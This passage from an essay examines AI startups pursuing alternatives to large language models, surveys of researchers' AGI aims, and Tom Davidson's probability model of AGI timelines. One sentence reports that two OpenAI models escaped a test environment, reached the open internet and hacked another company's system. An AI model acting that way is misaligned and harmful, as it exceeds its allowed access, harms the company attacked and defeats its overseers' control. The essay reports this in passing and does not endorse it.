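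It has not yet described one in public, though. In October 2026 it raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its value in January. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by then its founders were also describing a more practical goal. They had been writing their own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and co-founder Asher Spector said that even 10% more performance from each chip would be extremely valuable. That is probably true, and LLM developers would be obvious customers, but making chips run faster doesn't require changing how AI learns.

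Core Automation, the company Jerry Tworek started after leaving OpenAI, aims for models that need 100 times less data and learn continuously from experience. By Flapping Airplanes' estimate, a hundredfold improvement would still leave models at least 1,000 times less data-efficient than people. Continual learning may matter more, because simply continuing to adjust an LLM's parameters after training tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. A system that could learn a new job without losing its ability to do the old one would overcome one of the main objections to LLMs, whether or not it still used a transformer.

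The Decoder reported that Core Automation was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion. Flourish, which wants to develop brain-inspired AI that uses less energy, was reportedly trying to raise about $500 million in May.

### Symbols, diffusion and a secret

Unreasonable Labs raised $13.5 million, far less than the others, to combine LLMs with symbolic reasoning. Its co-founder Yuan Cao compares an LLM to a dense net that always has small holes, no matter how much data and how many parameters its developers add. He thinks people come up with new ideas by revising a graph of concepts and the links between them, and wants to give AI something similar. His co-founder Markus Buehler, an engineering professor at MIT, believes LLMs can't make new scientific discoveries on their own, according to The Information.

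The company says its platform suggested a layered structure like a butterfly's wing when asked for a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet. Two journalists from Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary LLM, and thought its answer looked similar, though neither was an engineer. Scientists have published on butterfly-wing structures for decades, so the idea was probably in the LLM's training data, and the example doesn't show that the symbolic part of the company's platform added anything.

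Ndea, which François Chollet co-founded, is also trying to combine neural networks with explicit procedures. It has published research on searching for programs inside a neural network, so Chollet has found funding for at least one alternative to the LLMs he criticized.

Inception, Stefano Ermon's company, has raised $50 million and uses diffusion to generate text and code. An LLM normally writes text one piece at a time, whereas a diffusion model improves the whole passage over several rounds. Radical Ventures' *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs* says the big laboratories are unlikely to pursue this direction because their current approach is so productive. If so, Inception is doing work that would otherwise receive little attention, even though text diffusion may be closer to existing LLMs than the other designs described here.

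Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has by far the most money of these neolabs and has disclosed the least. By The Economist's count, it had raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. It published no research in its first two years, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). Sutskever has said that SSI studies overlooked aspects of how the human brain works, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*.

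In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that the company might be close to unveiling a product. *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (גלעד, 2026), from the newspaper's Hebrew edition, reported that the product would address the limited memory of current models and adapt to its user in real time. If this is right, the most expensive effort to build an alternative to the LLM could produce an LLM that keeps learning.

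### Companies that automate research

Some newer companies are pursuing a way of doing research rather than a particular design. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026. In December, he announced that it had raised $1.2 billion and employed 43 people (Dean, *Our Seed Round*, 2026). The company wants AI to propose a hypothesis, run an experiment, evaluate the result and learn from it, starting with machine-learning research (Infobae, *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones*, 2026). Discovery Loop will be the first to use the system it builds.

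Dean says agents have run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and that his staff are at least ten times as productive as people he has seen elsewhere. He gives no data for the second claim and names no new architecture. The loops could include tests of unusual designs or could all be small adjustments to familiar ones.

Recursive Superintelligence, which had fewer than 30 employees, raised $650 million in May to develop AI that improves itself, according to The Next Web (2026). Noeri, a company with a similar slogan, is easier to classify because it works with existing models. It adjusts the instructions and tools around them, chooses which model handles each step and sometimes adjusts the models too, according to *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026).

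Automated research could widen the search for new designs more cheaply than hiring people, because a small team could test many at once. But agents need a score to optimize, and the easiest scores to obtain are those on which LLMs already do well. This pressure could lead agents, like students, to make small improvements to LLMs.

### How many designs there are

The table compares the main companies. Funding is the latest round unless it says otherwise.

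| Company | What it changes relative to an LLM | Funding, and staff where reported | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Objective and data: predicts abstract descriptions, not text | Over $1 billion; 12 staff in March 2026 | Systems that plan and cope with new situations |
| World Labs | Objective and data: generates interactive scenes | $1 billion | World models |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Objective and data: learns from rewards, with no human data | Over $1 billion | Superintelligence through experience |
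| Flapping Airplanes | Objective, possibly the learning rule | $1.18 billion in total; a couple of dozen staff in October 2026 | AI that needs much less data and compute |
| Core Automation | Learning rule: continues learning from experience | Seeking $0.5–1 billion | Models that need 100 times less data |
| Unreasonable Labs | Architecture: adds symbolic reasoning to an LLM | $13.5 million | New scientific discoveries |
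| Inception | Objective: refines a whole passage at once | $50 million | Text and code from diffusion models |
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | About $8 billion in total | Safe superintelligence |
| Discovery Loop | No change disclosed; automates experiments | $1.2 billion; 43 staff in December 2026 | Solving problems in machine learning, science and engineering |

The October staff figure for Flapping Airplanes comes from Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*.

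Five designs are distinct enough to count separately: JEPA, world models that generate scenes, reinforcement learning from scratch, neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and text diffusion. Flapping Airplanes, Core Automation and SSI have described their goals more than their designs. If each developed its own new design, the total would be eight. Radical Ventures, an investor working from a much longer list of companies, sorts neolabs into six research paradigms, which is a similar number.

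Fewer of these companies are trying a different architecture. V-JEPA 2 consists largely of transformers, text diffusion models generally use them too, and Unreasonable Labs needs an LLM as one component of its system. The systems differ mostly in what they learn to do and what they learn from.

All five designs predate the present boom. Symbolic AI dominated the field in the 1970s, Sutton and Andrew Barto developed some of the basic methods of reinforcement learning in the 1980s, and LeCun and Silver had worked on their ideas for years at Meta and DeepMind. Investors have mostly given people working on existing designs more money and independence. This can still widen the range of designs that researchers explore, since a design that could not get enough compute inside Meta or Google may now get a proper test.

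AMI Labs, World Labs, Odyssey, Ineffable Intelligence, Unreasonable Labs and Inception together raised about $3.4 billion in the rounds described here. That is less than half of SSI's total and less than 0.5% of the four big companies' planned capital spending for 2026. Some of the money funds work that overlaps with research large companies already do, especially on world models.

### Whether a neolab can afford a proper test

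GPT-3 is a useful standard for a proper test because it was the model that showed how much a larger LLM could do. OpenAI trained its 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion pieces of text. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each piece of text, so the total was

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ calculations.

A modern AI chip might sustain 400 trillion calculations a second and cost $2.50 an hour to rent. At those rates, training GPT-3 would take about 220,000 chip-hours and cost around $550,000.

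A company with $1 billion can easily afford that. It could also pay $55 million for a run 100 times larger, which is somewhat above outside estimates of what GPT-4 required. Smaller trial runs would add only about 11% to the cost of the largest run if each cost a tenth as much as the next one up.

Several things could make the test more expensive. Most experiments fail, and a new design has no proven recipe. A design that ran at a tenth of the usual speed because GPUs didn't suit it would cost ten times as much, raising the cost of the larger run from $55 million to $550 million. World-model companies also have to pay for video, and reinforcement learning companies have to build environments for their systems to practise in. Unreasonable Labs could not afford even the $55 million run, though it doesn't need to train an LLM from scratch.

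Money also doesn't guarantee access to chips. Fortune noted that neolabs need fewer chips than companies like OpenAI but may still have trouble getting them. SSI solved this through a deal with Nvidia that gave it access to the Vera Rubin platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The companies say the deal will multiply SSI's computing power tenfold within a year. Discovery Loop gets its compute from Google Cloud, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

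A billion dollars should be enough to test most of the designs here if a neolab only has to show that its design improves faster with added compute than LLMs did. It may not be enough to beat the best LLM on sale, which will have had years of refinement and much larger budgets. But showing faster improvement could attract the money needed to compete with that LLM. OpenAI was once a research laboratory without much to sell, and investors hope to repeat its later success.

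Staffing may limit these companies more than money does. In March, AMI Labs had 12 employees and had raised over $80 million for each of them. A team that small can invent a design, but turning it into a general system will probably take many more people, and LLM companies have helped raise the salaries such people earn.

### Imitation among the alternatives

People who leave LLM companies can crowd into the same alternative. In March 2026, Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, predicted that "world models" would be the next buzzword and that within six months every company would use the term to raise money. Palazzolo and Hornstein reported in *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors* that more startups had entered the area after World Labs and AMI Labs, including one with a founder from Nvidia.

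LeBrun may have predicted the wrong buzzword for the second half of the year. Discovery Loop and Noeri promised AI that improves AI, as Recursive Superintelligence did in May. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that Mirendil, which raised $200 million in June, is also developing autonomous AI systems. These are only a few companies, but their similar aims suggest that neolabs respond to fashion much as other researchers do.

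The way investors choose neolabs encourages this. The Leonis Capital report compares the pricing of neolabs to an auction of researchers leaving large companies. Without products or published results to judge, investors look at who founded the company, who has agreed to join and how eager other investors are. Biotechnology investors also pay for years of research before any sales, but they can use clinical trials to check at fixed points whether a drug is working, while neolab investors have no equivalent.

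An unknown researcher with an unusual design will therefore struggle to raise as much money as LeCun or Silver can. The neolabs also share many investors. Nvidia has backed SSI, Flapping Airplanes, Recursive Superintelligence and Noeri, while Alphabet or its venture arm GV has backed Flapping Airplanes, Recursive Superintelligence and Discovery Loop. If a few investors overlook the same ideas, the 29 neolabs may explore a narrower range of designs than one would expect from 29 companies.

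Some imitation is useful, however. If a design produces no results until enough people and compute go into it, one small company is not enough to test it. Five companies working on world models may test that design better than one would, and they can learn from one another if they publish. Imitation is wasteful when a company adopts the "world model" label without changing its research, which is hard for outsiders to detect.

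### Products, secrecy and takeovers

Investors will eventually want a return. LeBrun says AMI Labs will move into products after exploring new ideas, and Flapping Airplanes plans to sell its technology. The easiest products to sell may be improvements to the LLMs that customers already use. Selling those could gradually turn a neolab into a supplier to the companies it set out to replace.

This pressure may not come soon. A company that spent $200 million a year could last five years on $1 billion, longer than many academic grants last. Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital, who expects the vast majority of neolabs to fail technically, told the Wall Street Journal that a startup whose AI is only slightly better than the alternatives doesn't matter. OpenAI can profit from a slightly better LLM because it already has customers, but a neolab without customers has less to gain from small improvements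 and more reason to attempt a difficult design.

Other researchers learn less from these companies when they keep their work secret. Nearly half of The Economist's 29 neolabs had published no code, and Empirical Health reports that a study by John Ioannidis and colleagues found no qualifying scientific output from more than half of 317 AI companies worth over $1 billion. A secret success may still bring AGI closer because the company can use it. Hiding failures is more wasteful, since another laboratory may spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars repeating them.

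A takeover could help a new design or end work on it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and funded reinforcement learning research there for years, before competition from ChatGPT led the laboratory to shift towards LLMs. A large company that bought AMI Labs could give JEPA far more compute than AMI Labs can buy, but it could also move the researchers to its main product. Large companies may also be able to get researchers or a share in a new design without a takeover. OpenAI and Meta hired three of Thinking Machines Lab's founders, and Alphabet already has a stake in Discovery Loop. Such stakes let a large company benefit from a new design without assigning its own researchers to it, which makes it easier to keep them on LLMs.

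## How many researchers aim at AGI, and whether the aim matters

The argument's third premise is that many researchers aim at AGI. Some company goals fit this premise better than others. Safe Superintelligence says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", as Singh reports, while Thinking Machines Lab wants to build AI that extends human will and judgement. Such goals are weak evidence of what a company's researchers want, and in the one survey that made AI researchers choose, fewer than a quarter put AGI first. It is also unclear how much the aim matters, because the Google researchers who introduced the transformer were mostly trying to improve machine translation.

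### Four kinds of aim

People who say the field is aiming at AGI may mean that companies announce it as their mission, that their investors hope to profit from it, that individual researchers want to achieve it, or that the work is leading there whether or not anyone intends it.

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and it defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft, a major investor, reportedly agreed with OpenAI in 2023 on a different test, under which AGI would have arrived only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*). A collection of narrow but popular products could pass that test, even though a truly general system sold at cost would fail it. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical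 staff, wrote in July 2026 that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. Yet if Gao found a way to make OpenAI's models more reliable, more customers might pay for them, and the company could spend the money on a larger model.

An aim brings AGI closer only if it changes what people work on. Inside a company, the mission probably does this more than an employee's private goal, because managers assign the projects and the compute. Someone who joined for the salary can contribute as much as a colleague who wants to build AGI. Professors choose their own topics, so their personal goals affect their research more.

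### How AGI became a company goal

The aim of building AGI is as old as the field. John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed in 1955 to study how machines could simulate every aspect of intelligence, and the workshop they held at Dartmouth College the next year gave AI its name. Decades of broken promises then made researchers wary of that aim. Before deep learning took off, many people in machine learning avoided even the phrase "artificial intelligence" and stressed the statistical rigour of their work, according to a report on the field's future by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025).

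The term "artificial general intelligence" caught on among a small group outside the mainstream. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited a book with that title in 2007, and an annual AGI conference began in 2008. Goertzel and two colleagues gave participants at the 2009 conference a paper questionnaire and got 21 replies, according to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). The response rate is unknown, so the replies don't show how many people were working on AGI, but there can't have been many.

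Shane Legg, who belonged to that group, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and they described their mission as solving intelligence. OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that they wanted to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. The company made AGI its formal mission in its April 2018 charter.

By 2023 AGI was a common goal among AI companies. GovAI's *New Survey*, a poll of experts about safety practices, listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as having the stated goal of building AGI. It also counted Microsoft and Meta as "AGI labs" because they did similar research. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta would try to build general intelligence, and in June 2025 he gathered its AI teams into a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta had already been training LLMs for years when it adopted the goal in 2024.

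This history suggests that investment only partly explains why researchers aim at AGI. DeepMind and OpenAI had that goal before they received most of their funding. Investment allowed them to hire thousands of people to pursue it, and their success then made the goal respectable for companies such as Meta.

### What researchers say in surveys

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) is a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. It reports the answers of 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who had done so. Nearly three quarters worked in universities.

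AAAI surveyed its community for the 2025 report. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were mainly academics, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. The figures on AGI come from Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* and from a summary in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

| Statement or question | When | Respondents | Result |
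|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | May–June 2022 | 327 | 58% agreed |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | May–June 2022 | 327 | 57% agreed |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP | May–June 2022 | 327 | 17% agreed |
| How likely is scaling current approaches to produce AGI? | 2024–25 | Up to 475 | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
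| Which should come first, AGI or systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit? | 2024–25 | Up to 475 | 23% chose AGI |

The 58% in the first row is the share of language researchers who agreed that understanding AGI should be a priority. It doesn't measure how many wanted to build AGI, since somebody who expected AGI to be a disaster could easily agree. Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use whichever definition they preferred. Of those who thought understanding AGI should be a priority, 74% saw recent models as progress towards AGI, compared with 37% of those who didn't.

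The AAAI question about priorities comes closer to premise three, but respondents had to choose between pursuing AGI and an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and many presumably want both. Preferring the balance doesn't mean rejecting AGI. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, most respondents either opposed halting AGI research until such systems could be fully controlled or thought a halt would be unenforceable.

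The AAAI percentages may also represent far fewer than 475 people. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI, the study of agents with physical bodies. If the AGI questions attracted similar numbers, about 150 to 260 people answered them. People with strong opinions about AGI were probably the most likely to answer.

Researchers can want much of what AGI would require without aiming at AGI. Of those who answered the AAAI questions on reasoning, 47% said a focus on human-level abilities was essential in reasoning research, and another 42% said it was valuable. Others share the goal but avoid the word. LeCun prefers "advanced machine intelligence", the AMI in AMI Labs. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI panel, told Brodsky in *Beyond big models* that people mean different things by AGI. A survey that used the term could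 therefore miss some of the people most determined to build human-level AI.

Researchers' beliefs about each other may influence their choice of topic as much as their own goals do. Respondents to the 2022 survey guessed on average that 47% of their colleagues would agree with the statement about scaling, but only 17% did. Michael and colleagues point out that young researchers may avoid a topic they consider important if they think the community doesn't value it. A doctoral student who doubted that scaling was enough might therefore have worked on it anyway, to please reviewers who privately shared those doubts.

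### How the surveys have aged

The NLP survey closed about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time AAAI's report came out in March 2025, the mood had changed again. Live Science wrote that recent model releases appeared to have stagnated, and some respondents cited GPT-5's absence as evidence. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organise the report, said that the gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since GPT-4, and that AI companies had invested too much to admit a mistake.

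OpenAI released GPT-5 five months later. In July 2026 the company disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Researchers who doubted in early 2025 that LLMs had much further to go may well have changed their minds. They could still have been right about scaling, because much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning.

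O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), partly to find out whether technology companies' priorities represent researchers' opinions. The paper is from March 2026, but the opinions in it date from the summer of 2024, before companies had released reasoning models, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

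All these surveys also give a professor with four GPUs the same weight as someone who directs a large training run. Most of the people with enough compute to build AGI work for companies, but company employees made up a fifth of the respondents in the AAAI and NLP surveys. The third premise could therefore be true of the researchers whose aims matter most, even if it is false of researchers in general.

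### What people at AI companies want

Not all employees of AI companies favour building AGI as fast as possible either. On 28 July 2026 a group of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI could soon automate AI research and might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace" such development. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next afternoon, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

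The letter's signatories asked only for the means to slow AI development if necessary, though Gold described it as a call for the government to slow development. Their reasons differed a lot. Gao wanted to go slower. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Dario Amodei signed while running Anthropic, which competes to build the most capable models. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed.

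Signing the letter is therefore poor evidence that someone opposes AGI. The letter begins with the hope that AI could help create a dramatically better future, and many signatories probably want AGI, but later or under stricter conditions. The signatories are also a small, self-selected share of the staff at companies as large as Google and Meta. The letter does show that working for a company with an AGI mission doesn't establish whether someone wants AGI, or how soon.

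These employees aren't necessarily holding AGI back. They explained that no company or country can easily slow down alone, and an employee is in much the same position. An employee who would prefer a slower race but keeps improving the next LLM is still speeding the race up. If AI takes over much of the research, employees' private goals will matter even less, because the AI agents will work on whatever the company tells them to.

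### What the inventors were trying to do

Premise three matters only if people who aim at AGI find things that others would not. The transformer suggests that such discoveries may not require that aim. The eight researchers who introduced it in 2017 tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. Earlier networks processed a sentence one word at a time, which made poor use of GPUs. The transformer processes all the words of a training sentence together, so the team could train a record-setting translation model in three and a half days on eight GPUs.

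"Attention Is All You Need" tested the transformer on translation and on analysing the grammar of sentences, and described plans to extend it to images, sound and video. The paper presented the transformer as a better component for practical systems and didn't claim that it was a route to AGI. Google had reason enough to do the work because it had a popular translation service to improve and plenty of chips.

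OpenAI had an AGI mission when it released the first GPT model in June 2018, two months after publishing its charter. It trained a transformer to predict the text of several thousand books, then adapted it to tasks such as answering questions. Groups without an AGI mission were pursuing the same idea. Researchers at fast.ai and the Allen Institute for AI had already trained older kinds of network on general text and reused them for other tasks. Google released BERT, a general-purpose transformer for language, that October.

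OpenAI differed more in how far it then scaled up its models. It made GPT-2 about 13 times as large as the first GPT, then made a far bigger jump to GPT-3, before it had much to sell. A company that only wanted better translation or search would have had little reason to spend so much on a system whose uses nobody knew yet. Google, by contrast, soon used BERT to improve its search engine.

Factors other than its AGI mission could also explain why OpenAI scaled the transformer to the size of GPT-3. OpenAI had no search business to protect, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019. Google also built very large models, including PaLM in 2022, which had about three times as many parameters as GPT-3. Somebody would probably have built a model of GPT-3's size without an AGI mission, but OpenAI's mission may have made it happen a year or two earlier.

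AlphaZero is a clearer case of the aim changing the work. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo, which defeated one of the world's best Go players in 2016, had learned partly from human games. DeepMind could have stopped there if it had only wanted to win at Go. But it stopped training on human games, then removed features specific to Go, until one algorithm could learn Go, chess and shogi from their rules alone. This made the research harder to finish, and the main reason to do it was an interest in general methods.

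But DeepMind's aim of building AGI didn't determine which general method it should pursue. Its researchers spent years on games while OpenAI was scaling text prediction. The early AGI conferences were full of people with the same aim, but neither the transformer nor GPT came out of their projects. If Silver's new company succeeds, DeepMind's long interest in reinforcement learning will look much wiser.

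In these cases, the aim seems to have mattered less for the invention than for the decision to generalise it or make it larger. These are a few famous successes, so they can't show how often an AGI goal has led people to waste money on a bad idea. They do suggest that AGI research depends partly on people with other aims. For example, an AGI company can scale up a translation model only if someone cared enough about translation to invent one.

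### Whether AGI is a good goal for the field

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their field's overall goal. They identify six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals, and they think talk of AGI makes each one worse. For example, researchers who all use the term may wrongly assume they agree about what to build. Vague claims about general intelligence are also hard to test, so researchers can interpret almost any result as progress.

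Two of the traps directly concern the search for new designs. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the first the "goal lottery", extending Hooker's idea of a hardware lottery. A goal can prevail because it suits current incentives, even without a good scientific or social case for it. Their examples include defining AGI by economic value and pursuing record scores on benchmarks. They compare the present to the decades when the field neglected deep learning for reasons that turned out to be wrong.

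The second is "generality debt", which means relying on a system's flexibility to postpone decisions about what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including performing many different tasks, being trainable for any task, and handling different kinds of data, such as text and images. Researchers could improve a model in one of these ways but not the others, and report only that it had become more general.

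"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" recommends that researchers choose many specific goals, divide compute more evenly among them, and give other disciplines and the people affected by AI more say. The transformer supports the case for specific goals, since it was developed for translation, which had a clear measure of success. If investment persuaded everyone to work directly on AGI, fewer people would be working on the kind of problem that led to the transformer.

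The best reply is that specific goals encourage specialised solutions. A team that only has to win at chess can fill its program with chess knowledge, which makes the program stronger at chess but useless for anything else. A team aiming at AGI has a reason to leave that knowledge out, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero, and to try a successful method on new problems. This is a good reason for some organisations to aim at AGI, but the whole field doesn't need to.

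Blili-Hamelin and colleagues respond to a more modest objection, that researchers could keep AGI as a goal if they defined it better. They cite a 2023 proposal to describe progress towards AGI in levels, like those used for self-driving cars, and concede that such efforts might avoid some of the traps. But they think people usually want AGI as a goal because it offers the field a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals.

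Researchers who want something like AGI can still disagree about how to build it, as LeCun, Silver and Chollet do. Chollet created the ARC benchmarks, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, partly to draw researchers away from LLMs. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that this helps, because developers end up competing for high scores on ARC just as they do on other tests. Their concern is reasonable, but it also applies to benchmarks with narrower aims, such as translation.

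Most of their objections are about whether AGI research is rigorous and benefits people, not how soon it will succeed. Similarly, *AGI and Democracy*, by Lazar and Pascal, asks whether democracies should allow companies to pursue AGI at all. Lazar and Pascal consider the question urgent because they think the people building the most advanced systems are working explicitly and aggressively towards AGI. Someone could agree with every criticism of the goal and still think that companies will reach AGI sooner if they pursue it.

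## Whether a larger search succeeds sooner

Most people would agree that a larger search for AGI is more likely to find a general architecture early, but they disagree about how much the size matters. Nobody can rerun the history of AI with a smaller field, so the evidence for premise four comes from simple probability models, other sciences, and arguments about what LLMs lack.

### Research as a series of attempts

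*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), treats AI research as a long series of attempts at AGI, all of which have failed so far. Davidson defines AGI strictly, as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost.

In one version of his model, an attempt is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever put into AI, where a researcher-year is one researcher working for one year. If the field has accumulated 100,000 researcher-years, the next attempt takes 1,000 more. By the time the total reaches 200,000, an attempt takes 2,000.

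Every attempt has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is. Davidson starts with a guess, f, for the first attempt and lowers it after each failure. After n failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

1/(1/f + n)

and the chance that at least one of the next m attempts succeeds is

m/(1/f + n + m − 1)

These formulas use one "virtual success", his term for a setting that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If f is 1/100, a hundred failures halve the estimate to 1/200. With ten virtual successes, the same hundred failures would lower it only to 1/110.

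When each calendar year counts as one attempt, his best guess for f is 1/300. He counted 64 failures between 1956, when the field began, and 2020, and estimated the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036. The formula gives 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%, which is the figure in his report.

To switch from calendar years to researcher-years, Davidson assumes that the first estimate would be right for a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. Such a field makes about 4.2 attempts a year, so f has to fall to roughly 1/1,270. He puts the growth of AI research at about 11% a year, based on the number of published papers. That gives about 670 failures by 2020 and 168 more attempts by 2036, which raises the chance of AGI to 168/(1,270 + 670 + 167), or 8%.

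The table gives his estimates for other growth rates, with f as the chance of success in the first calendar year.

| Yearly growth in total research | f = 1/1,000 | f = 1/300 | f = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| 7% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11% |
| 11% | 3.3% | 7.9% | 13% |
| 16% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 15% |
| 21% | 5.3% | 11% | 16% |

In the middle column, a field that grows seven times as fast is about 3.4 times as likely to reach AGI. The increase is less than sevenfold partly because Davidson assumes the same growth before and after 2020, so a faster-growing field has also made more failed attempts by 2020.

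### What a boom adds

A boom makes research grow faster, which adds future attempts at AGI without changing the number of past failures. If total research grows by 10% a year, the field makes about 10 attempts a year, and at 30% growth it makes about 26. Starting from 670 failures, the chance of AGI within ten years is 4.7% at 10% growth and 12% at 30% growth.

The total can keep growing at 30% a year only if the number of researchers also keeps growing. A field that has accumulated 100,000 researcher-years and has 10,000 researchers adds 10% to its total in the next year. If investment doubles the field to 20,000 researchers and it then stays that size, the total grows by 20% in the first year and by a smaller percentage each year after that. Over ten years the doubled field makes 110 attempts, nearly 60% more than the 70 it would have made with 10,000 researchers.

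The gain is even smaller if researchers duplicate one another's work. If the field's output rises with the square root of its headcount, doubling the headcount raises output by 41%, and the field makes 89 attempts in ten years. Davidson mentions such diminishing returns but leaves them out because they would not change his results, which assume steady growth. Diminishing returns matter more when a field suddenly doubles in size.

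His choice of a 1% increase also affects how much a boom is worth. If every researcher-year had the same chance of producing AGI, twice as many researchers would make twice as many attempts. Davidson's reason for using percentages comes from a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which

yearly progress = δ × L × A^φ

In Davidson's model, φ describes how earlier progress affects later research. It is positive if earlier discoveries help and negative if they use up the easy ideas. As long as φ is below 1, each 1% increase in total research eventually raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage, which is 0.5% if φ is −1. Davidson then assumes, though nobody can check this, that every 1% improvement in technology is equally likely to produce AGI.

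AGI may also need several breakthroughs, some of which can't begin until others are complete. In Davidson's models of this case, the chance of success starts very low, rises, and then slowly declines. After a few decades it is within a factor of two of the simpler model's. But these models don't assume a particular number of remaining steps. If many remain, and each takes years no matter how many people work on it, a boom will help less than any of these figures suggest.

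### Where the first guess comes from

Davidson chose f by comparing AGI with other ambitious projects, though he considers all the comparisons fairly weak. The one he finds most informative is with technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, and he thinks they could support values from 1/3,000 to 1/50. Inventions that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest a value below 1/130. The best data come from mathematics, where a notable unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

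A list of technologies that people eventually built leaves out those they never built, though Davidson tries to correct for this. His reviewers suggested other comparisons, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon. Most of those would imply a much lower f.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the report, notes that the choice of comparisons makes a very big difference to the conclusions. An error in the guide illustrates how big. The guide gives Davidson's best guess for f as 4%, but that figure is his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036. Using 4% as f would raise that estimate to 15%.

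The effect of a boom depends much less on f. For each of the three values in the table, raising growth from 10% to 30% for ten years makes AGI 2.4 to 2.7 times as likely. Someone who thinks Davidson is far too optimistic about AGI could therefore still accept his estimate of how much extra research helps.

His 8% estimate is of little use as a forecast today because he deliberately ignored evidence about how close AI was to AGI. That evidence would now include everything people have learned from LLMs since 2021.

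### The age of the current paradigm

Scott Alexander gets a much higher number from an even simpler rule. In the essay he wrote for Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, he grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and asks how long people should expect to wait for one. He uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. If the current paradigm is a years old, the chance that a comparable one arrives within t years is

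t/(a + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important advance within three years was 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which made it 16 years old. The same calculation gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as deep learning within about five years.

The formula follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the paradigm's life, which gives a 25% chance that today falls in its last quarter. If it does, the nine years already past are at least three quarters of the total, and at most three years remain.

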